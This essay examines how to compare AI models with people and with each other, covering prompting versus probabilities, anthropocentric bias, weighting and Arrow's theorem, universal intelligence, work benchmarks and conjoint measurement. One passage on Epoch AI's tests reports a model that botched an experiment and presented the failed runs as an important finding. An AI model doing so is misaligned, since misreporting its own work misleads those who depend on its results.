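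How a model is questioned can also change the result of a comparison with people. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical. The models were not very accurate and tended to say yes, unlike the people in the study. Jennifer Hu and colleagues then paired each of the same sentences with a close variant and checked which of the two a model assigned a higher probability. By that measure, models scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of sentence, the exception being a kind of nesting on which people are also near chance. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already warned that a wrong answer to a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

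Dentella and colleagues objected that this is unfair to people, because nobody can read probabilities off a person. Millière replies that the probabilities still show what a model is sensitive to and predict human judgments well. That is a good reply if the question is what a model has learned about grammar, but a weaker one if the question is whether people or models do better on the same task, because people never took the version that the models passed.

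### Two opposite mistakes

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think researchers apply Firestone's distinction in only one direction. Researchers suspect a trick when a model does well, but rarely ask whether something irrelevant got in the way when it does badly. Millière and Rathkopf call this failure *auxiliary oversight*. They also object to what they call *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks a real ability if it reaches the answer differently from people. A model that learned a general method of addition would be able to add, even if no person adds that way.

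Both are forms of anthropocentric bias, the tendency to judge models by human standards without justifying them. The opposite error is anthropomorphism, or crediting a model with human abilities on too little evidence. For example, a high score on a medical exam is weaker evidence of ability if the model has memorized the questions.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related error in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Buckner argues that critics examine the machine's score skeptically but pay little attention to how the human participants are chosen and scored, and that they then compare the machine with an inflated idea of what people can do.

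Dismissing one bias can introduce the other, as a dispute over analogy puzzles shows. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles about strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which those models did badly. People also have to count, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page.

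Researchers can test whether counting is the obstacle by giving the model a program that counts for it. If it is, the model should do much better. Without such a test, a defender of models could explain away any failure by calling some part of the task auxiliary.

The reasoning models that followed added another condition to match, the limit on reasoning. The same model can fail a problem under a short limit and solve it under a longer one. An examiner may allow people two hours and a model 30,000 tokens, but there is no set rate for converting hours into tokens.

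### Matching the questions or the demands

Testers who want to compare people and models fairly can give both identical questions, which is easy to check but leaves the demands unequal. They can instead equalize the demands, but this may require different instructions, examples or even pictures for each. To choose them, testers need a theory of what makes a task demanding for people and for models.

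No one has a complete theory of that kind for models. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a demand is informal. They judged demands to be low when a test resembled the model's training or narrowed the possible answers. Millière and Rathkopf define a demand more exactly, as something that lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Experiments can establish that something lowers performance. Whether it is independent depends on which ability the tester has in mind, as with long division in an algebra exam, and testers could disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

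Some comparisons are still better than others. Once Lampinen pointed out the difference in training, comparing trained people with unprepared models was no longer a reasonable way to find out which could learn the grammar. But several other designs are still reasonable, and some may favor people while others favor models.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a stricter rule in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper treats intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much it practiced. On this view, we should compare the intelligence of two systems only if they share a range of tasks and have similar *priors*, the knowledge they start with. Chollet's ARC puzzles, made of colored grids, are supposed to need only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as basic counting and the idea of an object.

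Chollet's rule excludes most comparisons that people want to make. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it has never handled a physical object. We could still ask whether it diagnoses patients more accurately than doctors do, because that is a question about skill, but we could not conclude from the answer that it was more or less intelligent than they are. The rule also requires a way to tell when priors are similar enough, which again requires the missing theory.

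### Nine kinds of people on one scale

Even with a well-matched test, researchers must decide which people to compare with the model. Online workers solved 77 percent of the original ARC puzzles, and graduates in science and technology solved 98 percent. A model that scored 90 percent would do better than the online workers but worse than the graduates.

In September 2026, researchers following the approach of Epoch AI's index tried to place nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts, on the same scale as AI models. A single scale couldn't fit them all. Most people get nearly everything right on simple visual puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. If a single number θ measures ability and expected scores always rise with θ, whoever has the higher θ should do at least as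 well on both tests.

The researchers produced a one-scale index only by removing eight benchmarks that people find easy. Their main version kept all the benchmarks and used four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human tier on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

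Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and the statistical model didn't produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions. They required the estimates to rate experts at least as high as generalists on every skill, and they favored estimates that rated each new AI model above the previous one in its family.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, though both solutions fitted the scores equally well:

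| | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Long practical tasks | Best models about level with skilled generalists | Best models close to passing every human tier |
| Abstract puzzles | Best models probably above the average person | Best models still below the average person |

This disagreement is mostly ordinary uncertainty, and testing more people could reduce it. The tiers are harder to fix, because no single group of people took all the tests in a tier. On a set of difficult math problems, a computer science student who didn't especially like math represented the skilled generalist, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad represented the domain expert. Online workers represented the average person on one test, and three volunteers did on another. On a test of research-level math, about 40 people represented the committee of experts, working in teams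 with four and a half hours and internet access.

Sources can also give different scores for the same tier of people. The index used 81 percent for experts on the hardest set of GPQA questions, while *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the score at about 70 percent. The best models now exceed both figures, but when models were scoring 75 percent, they had passed the experts by the second figure and not by the first.

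### Everyone as the reference group

Romero and colleagues propose to replace convenient groups with the whole population of the world. They rate the demands of each test question on 18 scales, such as attention and knowledge, with levels from 0 to 5. They then want each level to correspond to a share of humanity. If a proportion p of people would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

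so each step up divides the number of people who succeed by B. The original scales assumed that B was about 10 everywhere, which would mean that one person in 1,000 succeeds at level 3.

The calibration gave a B of about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. If the rule held exactly, one person in 4,900 would reach level 3 in attention, compared with one in 130 in knowledge. An AI system at level 3 on both original scales would look equally good at attention and knowledge, though far fewer people could match its attention. For comprehension, B was close to 1, so people found the questions rated as harder barely more difficult than the others.

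No one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues had language models estimate how one would score. They gave the models each question, a description of the people who had attempted it, those people's success rate, and a description of the target population. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from the results of a subgroup, such as its younger members.

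On a set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of school math and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of between about 0.5 and 0.7 with the true results, while the subgroups' unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83. The language models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the ordering of questions worse on the test with the greater variety of countries. This is a poor sign for a method meant to cover the world, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that its errors grow with cultural distance.

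They also answer the charge that it is circular to measure AI on a scale built with AI. They say we could take the average length of a human foot as our unit and then use it to measure feet. They are right that a unit can come from anywhere. But someone still has to measure the average correctly, and their scale relies on a language model to estimate answers that most of the world's people never gave.

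Using all of humanity as the reference group is a choice of definition, and a reasonable one for a claim about "human level". A hospital would find a comparison with its own doctors more useful. Both comparisons still need matching conditions for people and models, because a question that one person in 1,000 can answer may be hard for people only because they have to hold a long list in memory, while a model can reread it.

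## When "better than" is an empirical claim

Suppose testers have settled on a procedure and scored every system on every task. Someone still has to turn the scores into a ranking. With one task, the scores determine the ranking. With several tasks, a ranking has to meet three conditions before "A is better than B" can be a plain fact about A and B.

The ranking must be *complete*, meaning that for any two systems it puts one ahead or declares a tie. It must also be *transitive*, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Giving each system a single number guarantees both, because we can always put numbers in order. The third condition, which is harder to meet, is that the ranking must stay the same under every admissible choice of tasks and of weights, which set how much each task counts.

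### When weights reverse a ranking

Take a math benchmark with easier and harder problems. System A solves 40 percent of the easier problems and 20 percent of the harder ones. System B solves 60 percent and 5 percent. If the harder problems carry a share w of the weight, the overall scores are

A: 40(1 − w) + 20w = 40 − 20w

B: 60(1 − w) + 5w = 60 − 55w

A leads when 35w is greater than 20, that is, when the harder problems carry more than 4/7 (about 57 percent) of the weight.

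The people who build a benchmark may never think about w, but if every problem counts equally, w is the share of problems that are harder. With 80 easier problems and 20 harder ones, B wins 49 to 36, but with 20 easier and 80 harder, A wins 24 to 16.

This can happen whenever neither system is at least as good as the other on every task. In that case A wins some task, say by a points. Give that task nearly all the weight, 1 − ε, and divide the remaining ε among the others. If D is the most by which A trails on any task, A's overall lead is at least

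(1 − ε)a − εD

which is positive as long as ε is smaller than a/(a + D). So A comes out ahead even though every task still counts for something. B also wins some task, and the same argument applied to that task puts B ahead.

If A is at least as good as B on every task and better on at least one, A *dominates* B. B then can't rank ahead of A, whatever positive weights we give the tasks, because B isn't better on any of them.

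Dominance depends only on the order of the scores within each task, so it is meaningful even if the scores are ordinal. The 57 percent figure also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If we measure the gaps in log odds, as Hu and Frank did, B leads by 0.81 on the easier problems and A leads by 1.56 on the harder ones. A then wins if the harder problems get more than 34 percent of the weight.

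How tests are weighted matters less when a system scores close to the maximum on each of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of difficult math problems, and 99.9 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. No weighting of those two tests could put a rival more than 2 points ahead of it. But when scores are this high, the tests are also of little use for telling the best systems apart.

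### Majorities that go in circles

We might try to do without weights by counting how many tasks each system wins. (This gives every task one vote, which is a weighting too, though one that ignores the size of each win.) Here are invented scores for three systems:

| System | Math | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Suppose three AI systems are compared on math, writing and coding. A beats B on math and writing, B beats C on math and coding, and C beats A on coding and writing. Each comparison has a winner, two tasks to one, but no system beats both of the others. A company that switched whenever another system won most of the tasks would go from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and pay for the move each time. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, notes that many practical methods for comparing AI agents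 are non-transitive.

Perhaps a cleverer way of counting would avoid the circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that limits what any such method can do. To apply it here, treat the tasks as voters and the systems as candidates. Each task ranks the systems, and a rule combines those rankings into one. We would like the rule to have these properties:

- **Unanimity:** if every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
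- **Independence:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B, and not on how any other system does.
- **No dictator:** no single task always determines the overall ranking.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no rule with all these properties can produce a complete and transitive ranking from every possible set of votes.

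Averaging each system's rank across tasks violates independence. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and loses to B on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Suppose a third system, C, then joins the comparison. It comes last on the three tasks A wins, and finishes behind B but ahead of A on the other two. B's average rank is still 1.6, but A's worsens to 1.8, so B now leads even though neither system's answers have changed.

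Allowing a dictator would mean ranking systems by one benchmark and ignoring the rest. Alexander gives a reason to avoid this. In any single environment that contains no chance, an agent that repeats another agent's successful actions without paying attention to what is happening earns the same reward. Similarly, a system that had memorized the answer key to a fixed exam would score as well as one that worked out the answers.

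The theorem does not apply to averaging the scores themselves, because an average uses the sizes of the differences as well as their order. But averaging treats a 10-point gain in coding as worth as much as a 10-point gain in writing, and the way the two tests were scored does not guarantee that.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that a rule must work for any set of votes, but real benchmarks produce far fewer patterns of results than they could, as the nearly one-dimensional scores on Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity tasks suggest. If every task ranks the systems in the same order, any sensible rule will return that order, so the theorem by itself does not make a particular leaderboard arbitrary. Someone who thinks a leaderboard is arbitrary has to find tasks that rank the systems differently, such as the math and software engineering tests that put GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in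 opposite orders.

### What every admissible weighting agrees on

Completeness is probably the easiest property of a ranking to give up. Let W be the set of admissible weightings. We can say A ranks at least as high as B only if A's overall score is at least B's under every weighting in W. This relation is transitive, because if A scores at least as high as B under each weighting, and B scores at least as high as C, then A scores at least as high as C. But it may leave some pairs unranked. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a *partial order*.

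How many pairs of systems can be ranked depends on W, the range of weights people accept. In the math example, B is better if people accept giving harder problems 10 to 50 percent of the weight, A is better if the range is 60 to 90 percent, and neither is better if it is 30 to 70 percent. The gap between the two systems changes linearly with w, the weight on harder problems, so a tester only has to check the two ends of the range.

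If W contains every positive weighting, the partial order ranks one system strictly above another only when it dominates the other. Narrowing W can add comparisons but can't reverse a strict lead. If W contains only one weighting, every pair is ranked. The same method works for test procedures. Llama3.2-3b didn't outscore mixtral-8x7b on any of Parupudi's 26 procedures, so no weighting of them could put it ahead.

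If every weighting in W gives the same ordering, that ordering doesn't depend on which of them we choose. It still depends on W, and a conventionalist could point out that somebody had to choose W as well. But people who would never agree on an exact weight may well agree on a range. If one system does better throughout that range, they can agree that it is better, and the strong form of the thesis about AI fails for that comparison.

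### Giving weight to every possible task

The most ambitious way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a maze. An agent π has the universal intelligence

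Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. IQ tests also reward this preference. We continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

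By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, since chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded, and mostly repeats them, would rank higher. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but cannot be run as a test.

It also requires choosing a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program written for it. K depends on this choice because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translating program of fixed length, so switching machines changes the complexity of every environment by no more than a constant.

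A constant can still reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns the full reward of 1 in environment X and nothing elsewhere, and agent B does the same in environment Y. On one machine, X needs a 3-bit program and Y needs a 5-bit program, so A scores 1/8 and B scores 1/32. On another machine, X needs 5 bits and Y needs 3. Each program's length has changed by only 2 bits, but B now scores four times as high as A.

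Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, use programming languages to illustrate how the choice of reference machine matters. If the machine resembles Lisp, a language built around lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists get more weight. If it resembles Prolog, a language built around logical rules, environments governed by such rules get more. A developer who wanted a high score would work on whichever kind of environment got more weight.

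Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's intelligence score almost without limit. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition has the highest possible intelligence on a given machine. They constructed an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Another reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, so on that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also showed that every agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine.

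Comparing agents without weights doesn't help. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If agent B does better than agent A in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. We can then construct an environment that reproduces that history and from then on rewards only agents that act as A did at that point. A does better there, so B doesn't dominate A. If every computable environment and every weighting is admissible, no agent ranks above another in the partial order.

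Defenders of universal intelligence can answer that nobody would choose such strange machines, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose among simple machines. Legg and Veness add that very powerful agents would score highly on any machine if they could practice on sample environments first.

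It is hard to define what makes a machine natural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to derive a natural weighting of machines from how easily they imitate one another. He found that no such weighting exists. We could instead require that a machine and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short translating programs, but someone has to choose the standard machine, and the requirement excludes fewer machines than it seems to. One of Leike and Hutter's bad machines can imitate the good one with about 10 extra bits when the tolerance in their proof is 0.001.

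Researchers can test whether ordinary machines rank agents similarly in practice by running the same agents on several machines and comparing the results. Legg and Veness built a working version of the measure, but their first tests concentrated on one very simple machine, based on BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generated random BF programs, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that agents earned. They also had to choose how long a program could run before they discarded it, and settled on 1,000 steps per agent turn. The defence is plausible but needs more evidence, because a ranking from one machine can't show whether other natural machines would produce a similar one.

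Alexander's other approach is to treat the comparison as an election in which each environment votes for the agent that does better in it. Arrow's theorem applies only to a finite number of voters. With infinitely many, some voting rules satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator. Each of these rules depends on a list of winning blocs, which mathematicians call an *ultrafilter*. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all remaining environments is a winning bloc. If the environments are numbered, and A does better in all the even-numbered ones while B does better in all the odd-numbered ones, some ultrafilters make A the winner and others make B the winner. Nothing about the agents determines which ultrafilter to use. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but they can't write down an example.

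Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could resemble the real world, and so weight each challenge by how likely an agent is to meet it. The idea is attractive, but anyone building such a machine would have to find out which challenges are common in the real world and decide whose part of the world to look at.

### Who chooses the tasks

The makers of benchmarks for paid work face this decision directly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compare three such benchmarks: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. A fourth, GDPx, came out in November 2026 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They draw their tasks from quite different places:

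| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations with much digital work, in the nine industries that add most to US GDP | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Past freelance projects that people can judge by looking or listening | 4% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Tasks devised by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | 30% (February 2026) |
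| GDPx | 11 fields in which its makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable | 12% (November 2026) |

Scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents aren't comparable. A system scores on GDPval when experts like its work at least as much as a professional's, whereas on APEX-Agents an AI judge marks the work against a list of required facts.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced AI earns a high return, so they include chip design and quantitative trading and leave out government, real estate and insurance. This makes sense for an investor who wants to follow the most advanced models. A government department that wants help answering letters from the public would have good reason to prefer GDPval, which includes the task of answering an inquiry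 about a federal savings plan.

Other choices depend more on what is practical for the testers. Tasks in the Remote Labor Index lean toward animation and design because raters had to be able to inspect the results. The makers of APEX-Agents used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how much this made the tasks differ from ordinary work. If a benchmark's makers keep the tasks that one model fails, that model will be at a disadvantage when compared with other models.

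Evidence can rule out some tasks regardless of the comparison's purpose. Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, as if that period were still to come. A newer model can look up what happened, so the task no longer tests forecasting.

Buyers can weight the remaining tasks to suit their own work, but for public claims about which model is more capable, benchmark makers set the weights in practice. Some of them, such as OpenAI with GDPval, also make models that the benchmark compares. This is a good reason for benchmark makers to fix the weights before they see any results, though it doesn't prove that the choice of tasks was unfair. If they also publish the scores for each task, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

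### Two tests of real work

When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, the choice of tasks decided the ranking. By mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But when Hong gave them tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the scoring of an earlier round in October. Each task had a list of things Epoch AI would expect of an employee's work, and the score was the share of them that the model's work satisfied. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model. According to *The Epoch Brief*, the round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

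Fable 5.2 is therefore the better model for Epoch AI's own work, but other employers have less reason to conclude that it is better for theirs. An average gap of 17 points across 11 equally weighted tasks adds up to 187 points, so two tasks on which one model did very well and the other failed almost completely could account for nearly all of the gap.

Another test of professional work gave the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks, though they called it bad at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. If both tests are admissible, neither model dominates the other, and we could favor either one by giving enough weight to the test it led. A partial order that allowed all those weightings would leave the two models unranked, even though each test has a clear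 leader.

Epoch AI also changed its set of tasks, which could affect a close comparison. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. On the remaining tasks, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 percent. Dropping a solved task makes sense if the aim is to track what AI still can't do. But if GPT-6 Astra was worse at making charts, keeping the task would have put Fable 5.1 ahead.

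Scores also depend on how the requirements within each task are weighted. Hong and colleagues point out that models may earn their points on the easier requirements. The models were good at suggesting promising research directions but worse at designing experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An editor might well decide that this mistake made the whole report worthless, however many other requirements the report met.

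Hong and colleagues write that all of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The same was true in November, so if Epoch AI had counted only finished tasks, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have tied at zero instead of being 17 points apart. A company has reason to care about those 17 points if its staff can correct a draft, but if it needs work it can use without checking, it has no reason yet to prefer either model.

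## When "how much better" is an empirical claim

Suppose an AI model gets each step of a long calculation right 90 percent of the time, its successor 95 percent, and the next model 99 percent. Accuracy per step rose by 5 points and then by 4, so progress seems to be slowing down. But suppose the calculation has ten steps, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of getting all ten steps right rises from 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and then to 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. These gains are about 25 points and then about 30, so by this measure progress seems to be speeding up.

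| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps right | 90% | 95% | 99% | 5, then 4 |
| Ten steps right in a row | 35% | 60% | 90% | 25, then 31 |
| Average number of steps to the first mistake | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10, then 80 |

All three measures put the models in the same order. But the second gain is 0.8 times the first by one measure, 1.2 times by another and 8 times by the last. Anyone who claims progress has slowed has to say which measure they mean, or give a reason to think one of them is the right measure of ability.

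In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. When models earned credit for a sum only if every digit was right, scores stayed near zero and then shot up as the models got larger. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead, the same models improved smoothly with size.

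Few people now doubt that scoring can create a jump in this way, but the dispute isn't over. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models did no better than chance until they became good enough at predicting text, even under scoring that gave gradual credit. A smooth scale also isn't necessarily the right one, since someone who needs all ten steps to be correct has good reason to care about the measure that jumps.

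Ordinary benchmark scores have a similar problem. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 points means 60 more problems solved. The model may have become much better at math, or it may have gained one missing skill that all 60 problems needed. To say how large the improvement was, we need some reason to think differences between scores correspond to differences in ability.

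### From comparisons to numbers

In the second half of the twentieth century, psychologists and mathematicians worked out what such a reason would look like. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, explain that the theory starts with an *empirical structure*, a set of objects and the relations people observe between them. The next questions are whether we can assign numbers to the objects so that relations between the numbers match the observed ones and, if so, which other assignments would match equally well.

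Length is the simplest case. We can compare two rods by laying them side by side, and we can combine them by laying them end to end. We want a number f(a) for each rod a such that

f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b

f(a joined to b) = f(a) + f(b)

Such numbers exist only if the rods meet certain conditions, most of which we can check. For instance, it must not matter which rod we lay down first. If the rods meet these conditions, we can prove that the numbers exist and that we can change them only by multiplying them all by a positive constant. Length is on a ratio scale because of this theorem rather than by convention.

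If we can observe only an order, we get only an ordinal scale. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes someone ranking items by preference. We give the first item any positive number r. If the person prefers the second item, it gets r + 1/2, and otherwise it gets r/2. An item that falls between two others gets their average. The numbers always reproduce the ranking, but the sizes of the differences between them are arbitrary. Perrier's relation between AI systems, "is at least as capable as", also gives only an ordinal scale by itself.

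The physicist Norman Campbell argued that psychologists could not measure anything properly because they had no equivalent of laying rods end to end to add their lengths. AI testers don't have one either. We can make two models work together, but we have no reason to expect the pair's ability to equal the sum of their individual abilities.

Thalos (2023), in *The Logic of Measurement*, distinguishes getting an accurate value for a quantity from establishing that the quantity belongs on a given scale at all. A tester who runs a benchmark a thousand times will know a model's score very accurately, but not whether equal steps in score are equal steps in ability.

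### Using items as a ruler

In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that we can sometimes get the sizes of differences from order alone. (The economist Gérard Debreu had published a version in 1960.) Their method, *additive conjoint measurement*, works when two separate things affect one result. In an AI test, these could be the ability of the model and the easiness of the item, and the result is how often the model succeeds. Here are some invented success rates:

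| Model | Item X (hard) | Item Y (medium) | Item Z (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| C | 58% | 70% | 90% |

We can compare the gaps between the models using only the order of the nine percentages, without assuming that a percentage point is worth the same everywhere. From model A on item X, switching to item Y gives 45 percent, while switching to model B gives only 40, so the step from X to Y is bigger than the step from A to B. From model B on item X, switching to item Y gives 55 percent, while switching to model C gives 58, so the step from B to C is bigger than the step from X to Y. C is therefore further ahead of B than B is of A.

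We did assume that the step from X to Y is worth the same to A as to B. More precisely, we assumed that each model has a number for ability (a, b, c) and each item a number for easiness (x, y, z), and that a higher sum always goes with a higher success rate. That assumption has consequences we can check. Every item must rank the models in the same order, and every model must rank the items in the same order. The table must also satisfy *double cancellation*:

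If A on Y ≥ B on X, and B on Z ≥ C on Y, then A on Z ≥ C on X.

To see why, write the two conditions as sums and add them:

a + y ≥ b + x

b + z ≥ c + y

a + b + y + z ≥ b + c + x + y

The b and the y appear on both sides, so they cancel and leave a + z ≥ c + x.

In the table, 45 is at least 40 and 80 is at least 70, so A's score on Z has to be at least as high as C's on X, and it is, by 60 to 58. Adding abilities of 0, 1 and 3.5 to easiness values of 0, 2 and 5 reproduces the order of all nine percentages.

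If the 58 were 65, C would still rank first and A last on every item, and X would still be the hardest item for every model. But double cancellation would fail because 60 is less than 65, so no ability and easiness values could be added to reproduce the order of the scores. The ranking of the models would be as well supported as before, but we could no longer use the items to compare the gaps between models.

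Three items don't fix the gaps between abilities exactly. Abilities of 0, 1 and 4 would also fit the original table, with easiness values of 0, 2 and 5.5. Many items, each only slightly easier than the last, would narrow the range of values that fit. Luce and Tukey proved that with fine enough steps, and some technical conditions, we can change only the zero and the unit, so the abilities are on an interval scale. "C's lead over B is twice B's lead over A" would then be an empirical claim, because the success rates might have contradicted it.

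Even a rough measure can be useful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, observes that people can often rank gaps by size without being able to measure them. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger.

### Checking the table

Measured success rates have sampling error, which makes double cancellation hard to test. With 100 attempts per model at each item, a difference between 60 and 65 percent could easily be luck. Each model would need about 750 attempts at each item for that 5-point difference to be twice its standard error.

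In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), Perline, Wright and Wainer tried the method on records of 490 released prisoners. The United States Board of Parole had scored the prisoners on nine yes-or-no items, such as whether they had finished school and whether they had held a job. The researchers grouped them by total score and calculated how often each group got a point on each item. They then used a computer to search for the increasing transformation that would make these rates most nearly additive. The resulting values for the groups had a correlation of 0.997 with those from the Rasch model, which assumes a particular transformation in advance.

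That is less impressive than it sounds, because any two scales that agree on the order tend to correlate strongly. For example, the numbers from 1 to 8 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. The Rasch model also passed an overall test of fit on these records, but that test did not reveal a problem with individual items. When the researchers checked whether each item was equally easy, relative to the others, for high and low scorers, six of the nine items failed.

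Perline and colleagues had to group people because people remember questions, so one person's repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. AI testers can reset a model and ask again as often as their budget allows, so they can run the experiment that psychologists could only approximate. In practice, they make few attempts. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, gave each agent four attempts at each of 250 tasks, so the measured success rate on a task could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent.

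### Constant gaps in log odds

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is the simplest form of item response theory, P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is ability and b is difficulty. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), work out as e^(θ − b), so the logarithm of the odds is just θ − b. If models A and B attempt the same item, the difference between their log odds is

(θ_A − b) − (θ_B − b) = θ_A − θ_B

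Item difficulty cancels when we subtract one model's log odds of success from another's, so the gap is the same on every item and the comparison doesn't depend on which items we chose. Rasch called this *specific objectivity*. The Rasch model is also a case of additive conjoint measurement, since log odds are the sum of ability and easiness (−b).

*CWE-bench* gives an example. Its authors fitted a Rasch model and divided the agents into three tiers. They predicted that the top tier would solve the task of median difficulty 77 percent of the time, the middle tier 61 percent and the lower tier 42 percent. From these figures we can work out what the model predicts for a task that is 2 units harder:

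| Tier | Median task | Log odds | Harder task | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 77% | 1.21 | 31% | −0.79 |
| Middle | 61% | 0.45 | 17% | −1.55 |
| Lower | 42% | −0.32 | 9% | −2.32 |

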